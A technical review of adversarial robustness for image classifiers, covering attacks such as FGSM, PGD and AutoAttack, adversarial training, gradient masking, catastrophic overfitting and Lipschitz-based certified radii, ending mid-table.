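# Certified training and empirical defences against adversarial examples: guarantees and dependence on the attack

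## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the standard illustration, an attacker changes the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts too small to notice, and the neural network assigns the new picture to an unrelated class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a set of photographs until AlexNet, an image classifier of the period, labelled every one of them "ostrich", although a person could hardly see any difference.

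Adversarial changes fool a classifier more because of their direction than their size. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found changes that reduced a network's accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

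Defences against adversarial examples are either empirical or certified. An empirical defence, mostly adversarial training, runs an attack against the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. A certified defence trains the network so that a proof can rule out every successful attack within a stated set of input changes. Papers on both report robustness as a percentage of test inputs. For empirical defences, this is the percentage classified correctly under the attacks tested, and for certified defences it is the percentage for which the proof succeeds, so comparing the two requires careful definitions.

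### Scores, margins and norms

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is right. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point as this distance. A large logit margin does not guarantee a large input margin. For example, multiplying every logit by ten makes the logit margin ten times larger but leaves the boundaries between classes, and therefore the input margin, unchanged.

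The distance between two inputs depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. For a change δ with one entry per pixel, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. An ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker alter every pixel by up to that limit, while an ℓ1 limit caps the total change across all pixels.

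The perturbation set contains every change δ that the attacker may make to an input. It is usually the ball of all δ whose norm is at most some radius ε. A classifier is robust at an input, relative to this set, if it outputs the correct class under every change in it.

The choice of set is a modelling decision. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivate the ℓ∞ ball by noting that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use ℓ∞ balls as a stand-in for visual similarity and leave fuller notions of similarity to later research. The definition also assumes that no change in the set alters the true class, which is a safe assumption at 1/255. Goodfellow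 and colleagues use ε as large as 0.25 on MNIST, and justify this by noting that the pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the digits.

### A linear example

For example, a classifier might assign a pair of numbers x to one of two classes by the sign of the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w = (3, 4). If a correctly classified input has score 1, an attacker wants the smallest change δ that moves it to the boundary, the line where the score is zero. Such a change must satisfy w·δ = −1.

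Under the ℓ∞ norm, once the attacker has changed the first number, changing the second by the same amount doesn't make the perturbation any larger. Lowering both by t lowers the score by 7t, so the score reaches zero at t = 1/7. Under the ℓ1 norm the changes add up, so the attacker changes only the second number, which has the larger weight, and lowers it by 0.25. Under the ℓ2 norm the smallest change that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it.

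| Norm that measures the change | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Its size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−1/7, −1/7) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.25) | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The denominators 7, 5 and 4 are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of w. Every norm has a dual norm, which for a vector w is the largest value that w·v can take when v has size at most 1, measured in the original norm. A change of size ε can therefore lower the score by at most ε times the dual norm of w, so the distance to the boundary is the score divided by that dual norm. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) contains the general derivation, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives the formula for every ℓp norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that with more than two classes, the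 same calculation applies to the difference between the weight vectors of the correct class and each other class, and the margin is the distance to the nearest of the resulting boundaries.

So one classifier has three different margins at the same input. In two dimensions they differ by less than a factor of two, but the gap widens as the number of dimensions grows. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If all the weights have the same magnitude m, the ℓ1 norm of w is 784m and the ℓ2 norm is 28m, so the ℓ∞ margin is 28 times smaller than the ℓ2 margin.

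The same arithmetic partly explains why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, here 784εm. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, the effects largely cancel, and the typical shift is 28εm. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted the pixels by ε = 0.25 in the attacker's chosen directions.

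### Robust training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the correct class's score falls relative to the others. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is now the logit margin. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss at the original input by the worst-case loss, the largest loss that any change in the perturbation set S can cause:

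min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, x is an input, y is its correct class, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause by changing a given input to a given network, and the defender chooses weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss at an input is small enough, no change in S can cause a misclassification there, whatever algorithm an attacker uses to look for one.

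For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a closed form. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weight vector w, and Goodfellow and colleagues used this to build a worst-case training objective for logistic regression.

Deep networks have no such formula. Many of them use the ReLU, a unit that outputs max(0, z), so positive values pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are active and which output zero, the network is a linear function, and fast linear programming algorithms can find its lowest logit margin over an ℓ∞ ball. The difficulty is the number of combinations, which can reach 2^n for n ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each. These are tiny compared with image classifiers, but 2^300 has 91 digits. They still proved several properties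 of these networks because their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs.

No method is likely to check robustness both exactly and quickly for every network. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. A method that solved every case of this problem quickly would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm in decades of trying. Checking robustness is a problem of this form, since it means deciding whether any input in an ℓ∞ ball scores higher for a wrong class than for the right one.

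Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that the original proof places no limit on how many digits the offending input might need, and that its encoding of true and false as real numbers is faulty. They repair both flaws and show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so making a network shallow does not avoid the hardness result. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It leaves open whether one can train networks on which proofs are easy, which is what certified training attempts.

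### Bounds from below and above

In place of the exact maximum, researchers use approximations, and these err in opposite directions.

An attack is an algorithm that searches the perturbation set for an input that the network misclassifies. PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss in repeated small steps, is the usual choice for training, and AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, is commonly used for testing. The search ends at one input in the set, and the loss there cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set, so an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

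A verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove that no change in the set alters the prediction. It typically computes limits on the scores that hold for every input in the set, and derives from them a value that the logit margin cannot fall below. These limits are usually loose, because they allow combinations of scores that no actual input produces. The loss calculated from them is therefore at least as large as the true worst-case loss. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) both describe adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and certified training in its basic form as minimising an upper bound.

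Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 2 at some input, which gives a loss of 0.13. The best available attack reduces the margin to 0.5, for a loss of 0.47. The verifier proves only that the margin never falls below −1, for a loss of 1.31. The true worst-case loss is therefore between 0.47 and 1.31. Whether the network is robust at this input remains unknown, because the attack found no misclassification but the verifier could not rule one out.

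Papers report these outcomes as percentages of a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a named attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the classification correct throughout the perturbation set. The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share of inputs at which the network is actually robust, but this is usually infeasible to compute for all but small networks.

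The order of these figures follows from looking at one input at a time. If a verifier has proved the network robust at an input, and the verifier is sound, then the network is robust there. If the network is robust there, the perturbation set contains no misclassified input, so no attack can find one. Every input that counts towards certified accuracy therefore counts towards true robust accuracy, and every input that counts towards true robust accuracy counts towards empirical robust accuracy. Averaging over the test set gives

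certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy,

which is how Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, state it. Clean accuracy sits above all three, because making no change at all is one of the attacker's options.

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack fails on 550 of those, and a verifier proves that 400 are robust. The network's certified accuracy is 40%, its empirical robust accuracy is 55%, and its true robust accuracy is somewhere in that range. For the same network, a better attack can only lower the upper bound, and a better verifier can only raise the lower one. This ordering is guaranteed only when the network, test set and perturbation set are the same, so a network with a certified accuracy of 40% may be more robust than a different network with an empirical robust accuracy of 55%.

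### Dependence on the attack and on the perturbation family

A robustness claim can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse, and the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) shows both.

Suppose a tester allows ℓ2 changes of size up to 0.3 but uses a crude attack that alters only the first input number. That attack needs a change of 1/3 to reach the boundary, so it fails and the classifier passes the test. But the boundary is only 0.2 away, and a better search of the same set would have found it. This dependence on the attack algorithm also occurs with serious attacks. On a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed changes averaging 3.0% of the image's ℓ2 length to cause a misclassification, while the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used needed 3.9%. Anyone who had only the older method would have overestimated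 the network's average margin by about 30%, and perhaps by more, since the newer method does not guarantee the smallest change either.

Now suppose that someone proves the classifier robust to all ℓ2 changes of size up to 0.19. No algorithm can then find a successful attack within that limit. But if an attacker lowers both input numbers by 0.15, the score falls from 1 to −0.05. This change has an ℓ∞ size of only 0.15, but its ℓ2 length is 0.21, so the proof doesn't cover it. The guarantee therefore depends on the perturbation family, which is the type of change considered, such as ℓ∞-bounded noise, ℓ2-bounded noise, rotation or fog. De Palma and colleagues call verified robustness "attack-independent", which is true for algorithms that search the stated set. A rotated or foggy photograph usually lies far outside any small ℓ∞ ball around the original, even though a person still sees the same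 subject in it.

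## How does adversarial training work, and how far does it depend on the attack?

Adversarial training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max problem with the loss at a perturbed input that an attack finds. The result therefore depends on the quality of the attack both during training and when someone measures the network's robustness.

### FGSM: a single gradient step

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss grows as that pixel gets brighter. For a small enough change δ, the loss rises by about g·δ, where g is the gradient. This is linear in δ, so, as with the linear classifier, an ℓ∞ attacker gains most by moving every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

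x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y))

FGSM needs only one gradient computation. It finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier with two classes and approximates it for a deep network, usually well enough to fool an undefended one. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They then trained the same kind of network on a loss that weighted clean images and their FGSM versions equally, recomputing the FGSM versions as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM images fell to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on images with random pixel changes of up to the same size still misclassified at least 86.2% of FGSM images. But the 17.9% applies only to FGSM, and a better search of the same ball might have found many more errors.

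### PGD: many small steps

A single large step can miss adversarial examples when the loss is not close to linear. Suppose an attacker may raise one input number by up to 1. A two-class network's logit margin falls linearly from 1 at no change to −1 at a change of 0.5, then rises to 3 at a change of 1. FGSM follows the initial slope and goes directly to a change of 1, where the margin is 3 and the loss is only 0.05. An attacker who takes steps of 0.2 and recomputes the gradient each time reaches a change of 0.4 after two steps, where the margin is −0.6 and the network misclassifies the input.

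Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is this kind of search:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x_t), y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the input back into the perturbation set if the step takes it outside. For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The search usually starts from a random point in the ball, and a tester can repeat it from many starting points and keep the most damaging result.

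PGD can still stop at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss even though another input in the ball has a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points, but the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. The argument also doesn't cover attacks that search without gradients.

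### Training against PGD

Mądry and colleagues' training procedure repeats the following steps for each batch of images:

1. Move each image to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Run PGD to raise the loss under the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, and update the weights to lower that loss.

The third step treats the perturbed images as fixed, although a change in the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss function is smooth and the attack has found a true maximum. The gradient at that maximum then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on perturbed images fell steadily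 throughout training.

On CIFAR-10 they allowed changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale and ran seven PGD steps of size 2 for each batch. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the method takes much more computation than ordinary training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the usual figure at more than ten times as much.

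Adversarial training also needs a larger network than ordinary training does, because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole ball around each image. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training produced an accurate classifier of the same size. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of their wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%, but the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack.

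### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues' TRADES is the main variant of this procedure, and it lets the user explicitly control the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. It is based on splitting the robust error into the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack and the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary.

TRADES has one loss term for each:

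min over θ of E [ L(f_θ(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x), f_θ(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how much the network's output on the perturbed image differs from its output on the clean image. Mądry and colleagues' loss instead compares the output on the perturbed image with the correct label. Because the second term doesn't involve the label, it can also use unlabelled images.

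TRADES also uses PGD to search for δ, but it first adds a tiny amount of random noise to the image. Without the noise, PGD would start at δ = 0, where the two outputs are identical and the gradient of their difference is zero, so it would never leave the original image.

A larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES achieved 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method in the same test, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

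### The same network under different attacks

Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks on two TRADES networks for CIFAR-10, all with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. The attacks included L-BFGS, named after the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used; C&W, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner; and MI-FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum.

| Attack | Accuracy, 1/λ = 1 | Accuracy, 1/λ = 6 |
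|---|---|---|
| None | 88.64% | 84.92% |
| L-BFGS | 84.41% | 81.58% |
| C&W | 84.03% | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | 59.10% | 61.38% |
| MI-FGSM | 51.26% | 57.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.90% | 56.43% |

All the figures in a column are upper bounds on the same network's robust accuracy, but some are far looser than others. Running only L-BFGS would have given 82% for the second network instead of 56%. The weak attacks also produce the wrong ranking. The first network looks more robust under L-BFGS and C&W, mainly because its clean accuracy is higher, but it is more than seven points worse under PGD.

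The name of an attack doesn't establish its strength either, because how the search is run can matter as much as the loss it uses. When Mądry and colleagues used PGD to maximise the loss function from Carlini and Wagner's attack, their own network's accuracy fell to 46.8%, almost as low as under ordinary PGD.

Some reported accuracies are impossible. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which gives a classifier no information about the original image.

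### Gradient masking and the record of broken defences

FGSM and PGD both need a gradient that leads towards adversarial examples. A defence can spoil the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, and researchers call this gradient masking. Such a network looks robust when tested with PGD because PGD searches in the wrong direction.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can obscure the gradient that an attacker uses. The defence may include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. It may transform the input at random, so that the gradient changes between runs. Or it may pass the input through so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. An attacker who knows about the defence can often work around these obstacles, for example by replacing the rounding step with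 a smooth approximation or by averaging the gradient over many random runs.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed an attack technique for each of the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. They tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. Zhang and colleagues list results for several of these defences. Four on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, 0%, 5% and 9% accuracy at the radius where Mądry and colleagues' network kept about 47% under PGD. One on MNIST, tested with ℓ2 changes, kept 55%.

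In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, including ten that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017, thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 and nine that Croce and colleagues broke in 2022. Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for one defence after studying how it works. They also argued that an attacker learns more from a defence's code than from the paper describing it.

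These counts show that designers' evaluations of their own defences are weak evidence that the defences work. The designers have to find the best attack on their own work, and a poor attack makes the result look better. We can't use the counts to estimate what share of all defences would fail, because researchers choose which ones to attack.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, takes some of that choice away from the designers. The suite has no settings to tune, and an image counts as robust only if every attack in the suite fails on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four main attacks:

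- **Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss**, a version of PGD that needs no manual tuning.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD**, which aims for particular wrong classes and uses a loss based on a ratio of differences between logits.
- **Targeted FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a decision boundary.
- **Square Attack**, a random search that uses no gradients.

The ratio of logit differences in the second attack counters a simple kind of masking. If a network's logits are large enough to give a margin of 200, the two-class cross-entropy loss is about 10^−87. Its gradient rounds to zero in single precision, so PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the ratio, so large logits alone can't mask the gradient in this attack. Square Attack covers more serious masking, which *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust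 Accuracy* (2025) gives as a reason why masked gradients are unlikely to inflate AutoAttack figures.

According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack also takes a manageable amount of compute and makes results from different groups comparable. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that it remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard.

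The suite has exposed problems even in well-established methods. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes training runs in which TRADES unexpectedly produced networks with masked gradients. Square Attack lowered these networks' accuracy more than PGD did, even though it has no access to gradients. Other runs with identical settings were unaffected. The problem was more common with a small 1/λ, small batches, a high learning rate and datasets with many classes. So a TRADES network's accuracy under PGD needs to be checked with a gradient-free attack, even if earlier networks trained in the same way have passed that check.

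AutoAttack can itself overstate robustness because it is not adaptive. It runs the same four attacks on every network, whereas good practice also includes attacks designed for the specific defence. This matters most for defences that add randomness or extra processing. *Auto-ART* cites work by Kassis and colleagues on diffusion-based purification, which uses a generative model to try to clean each image before classification. They found that testers had overstated its robustness by running the random cleaning step only once per image and by using faulty gradients. Robustness also collapsed in versions that took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

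Writing an adaptive attack takes expert time, and Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could write one. Their agents received the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and had to perturb the images within a set ℓ∞ limit. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half its value on clean images. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

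In the first version, the best agent on the research code broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 to run in the required form but made only 22 differentiable, so getting a usable gradient was a large part of the difficulty. In the final conference version, Carlini and colleagues report that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single model they name for research code, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

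The experiment provides little evidence about whether AutoAttack figures for adversarially trained networks are too high. Carlini and colleagues deliberately included only a few variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one would probably work on the others. They also warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not definitively break a defence, because they may have run some defences with poor settings.

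### Catastrophic overfitting

The clearest case of a network tuned to one attack algorithm comes from attempts to reduce the computation in adversarial training. Replacing multi-step PGD with FGSM removes most of it, but beyond a certain perturbation radius the network can suddenly lose its resistance to PGD while staying resistant to FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10, using a large network and AutoAttack. RS-FGSM starts from a random point in the ball and takes a slightly longer step. N-FGSM adds stronger noise and doesn't project the result back into the ball. The paper's own method, ℓp-FGSM, uses no noise and changes the norm that shapes the step.

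| Training method | Clean, ε = 4/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.86% | 61.58% | 84.89% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM | 86.58% | 54.85% | 80.14% | 35.77% |
| N-FGSM | 86.34% | 59.81% | 74.73% | 41.65% |
| ℓp-FGSM | 85.71% | 62.12% | 79.81% | 42.43% |

At 4/255, plain FGSM training is nearly the best of the four. At 8/255, it has the highest clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy. A developer who checked only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM could easily pick the one network with no robustness.

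The one-dimensional example above suggests how this happens. Training can reduce the loss at the FGSM point either by making the network robust throughout the ball or by bending the loss so that FGSM's single step lands on a point the network classifies correctly, while points closer to the original image are still misclassified. FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, so it tests only corners of the ball. Mądry and colleagues had already observed that networks overfit to this restricted set of examples at large ε. At small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar points, which fits the good result at 4/255.

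A random start raises the radius at which the collapse occurs, but doesn't prevent it. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a smaller network trained with R-FGSM, a one-step method with a random start, had 43.2% AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 and 0% at 12/255. FreeAT, which also needs little compute, had 28.0% at 12/255 and 0% at 16/255. Other remedies penalise a loss that bends too sharply within the ball. De Palma and colleagues prevent the collapse with losses from certified training.

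Robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020, is a different problem from catastrophic overfitting, and it affects multi-step PGD training as well. After a certain point in training, robust accuracy continues to rise on the training images but declines on test images, even though the attack is the same for both. The network fits its training images too closely, whereas in catastrophic overfitting it fits the attack too closely. A stronger training attack therefore helps with catastrophic overfitting but doesn't cure robust overfitting. The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out images stops improving. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a similar rule in 2014, because the error on clean held-out images had levelled off and they could no longer use it to decide when to stop.

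### How much do PGD-trained networks lose to stronger attacks?

Multi-step PGD training has held up much better against stronger attacks than FGSM training and the broken defences. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of PGD, and its accuracy fell from 50.0% under that attack to 45.8% under 20 steps. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% under one run of 40 steps to 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues trained TRADES with ten steps, and increasing the test attack from 20 steps to 1,000 reduced the accuracy of the network with 1/λ = 6 by only 0.18 points.

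Running PGD for more steps is a limited check, because if a network's gradients mislead PGD for 20 steps, they might also mislead it for 1,000. Attacks that don't use the network's own gradients are more informative. Mądry and colleagues also ran seven-step PGD on a separately trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network and tested the original on the resulting images. The original classified 64.2% of them correctly, compared with 50.0% when the same attack was run on it directly. If its gradients were badly masked, one would expect the transferred images to do more damage than the direct attack.

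Testing with PGD alone can still overestimate robust accuracy by several points. The network trained with ℓp-FGSM had 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255 but 42.4% under AutoAttack. Its training used a one-step attack, so the gap may be smaller after multi-step training, but the unstable TRADES runs show that it can occur there too.

Networks trained against multi-step PGD, then, have usually lost a few points rather than collapsed when the attack algorithm changes, as long as the attacker stays within the norm and radius used in training. This has been observed only for the attacks tried so far, and *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) points out that empirical defences in general are not guaranteed to remain effective against new ones.

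## How does widening the margin around an input become a proof?

Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation limit, ε, for every image, although some images lie much closer to a decision boundary than others. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) instead uses max-margin adversarial training, which aims to maximise each image's margin, its distance from the boundary. For each training image, an attack looks for the shortest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and training then lowers the loss at that point. This pushes the boundary away from the image, so each image effectively gets its own ε.

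MMA training widens the input margin but doesn't prove how wide it is, because the attack may miss a shorter perturbation than the one it finds. A proof needs an estimate that never exceeds the true margin.

### From a logit margin to a certified radius

The logit margin takes almost no computation, but it doesn't give a distance on its own, because scaling up the last layer's weights enlarges it without moving the decision boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of research on this problem, gives an example from CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a logit margin of 10.2 at one image, and the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A second network had a logit margin of only about 0.34 at the same image, which corresponds to a guaranteed radius of 0.24.

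The second network had a known limit on its Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If F(x) is the vector of logits, a limit of L means that

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂ for all x and δ.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) turns this limit into a certified radius. Suppose the logit margin is m and the attacker changes the input by an ℓ2 distance d. Let a be the fall in the correct class's logit and b the rise in some other class's logit.

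1. The correct class starts at least m ahead, so the other class can catch up only if a + b is at least m.
2. Both a and b are entries of the change in the logit vector, which has length at most Ld. Therefore a² + b² ≤ (Ld)².
3. Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b both equal Ld/√2, which gives a sum of √2·L·d.

No other class can catch up while √2·L·d is less than m, so the prediction stays the same for every change shorter than

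certified radius = m / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and a logit margin of 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. Papers on these networks commonly report certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, which needs a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.2. An attacker limited to this radius can change a single colour value by 36 of the 255 levels, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 levels each.

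Enlarging the logits no longer helps, because it enlarges L by the same factor, and Chiron and colleagues show that the radius doesn't change. Computing the certificate takes one ordinary pass through the network and no attack. It guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a misclassified image can also have a large radius, but it doesn't count towards certified accuracy. If L limits changes in the ℓ∞ norm instead, as in SortNet, each logit can move by up to Ld, so the radius becomes m/(2L).

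The certified radius is a lower bound on the input margin. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), bounding the gap between the two logits directly gives the exact ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, 0.2. For a deep network, the radius is usually smaller than the true distance, and the difference depends largely on how tightly one can bound the Lipschitz constant L.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

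Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. The usual substitute is an upper bound computed layer by layer. A linear layer stretches a change by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix, its largest singular value, and a ReLU never stretches a change. The whole network therefore stretches a change by at most the product of the spectral norms.

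This product can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, can find a tighter bound by treating the layers jointly, but ul Abdeen and colleagues point out that it scales poorly to large networks.

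Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used a local bound instead of a global one. For each competing class, they divide the gap between its score and the predicted class's score by the fastest rate at which that gap can change within a ball around the input. The smallest ratio is a safe radius if it fits within the ball, and they search for the ball size that gives the largest safe radius. They reasoned that a good classifier should be nearly flat within each class and change sharply between classes. A global constant depends on those sharp changes, even for inputs far from them.

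Hein and Andriushchenko also trained networks with a penalty on the differences between the gradients of the class scores at the training images. The penalty makes the gaps between scores change more slowly near the data, but the guarantee still comes from the separate local bound. On networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the local bound gave radii up to eight times larger than the product bound did. However, the computation it requires grows rapidly with depth, and they considered it obvious that global constants would be "too coarse to be useful" for deep networks.

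### Putting the certificate into the training loss

That prediction holds for networks trained without regard to the bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that training can make the bound much tighter. In Lipschitz-margin training, the user chooses a target radius c. Each step computes the product bound L, adds √2·L·c to every logit except the correct one, then applies the ordinary loss. With L = 1 and c = 36/255, every wrong logit rises by 0.2, so an image with a margin of 0.15 incurs the same loss as a misclassified image with a margin of −0.05. Training can reduce this loss by widening the margins or by lowering L.

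Each training step needs the spectral norm of every layer. Power iteration estimates it by repeatedly applying the layer and its transpose to a vector, until the vector lines up with the direction that the layer stretches most. Because the weights change little between steps, one iteration per step is enough, and it takes about as much computation as one extra image in the batch.

Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the certified radius on a small MNIST network with the distance at which DeepFool found an adversarial example, and split the gap into three factors.

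| | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from multiplying layer constants | 39.9× | 1.42× |
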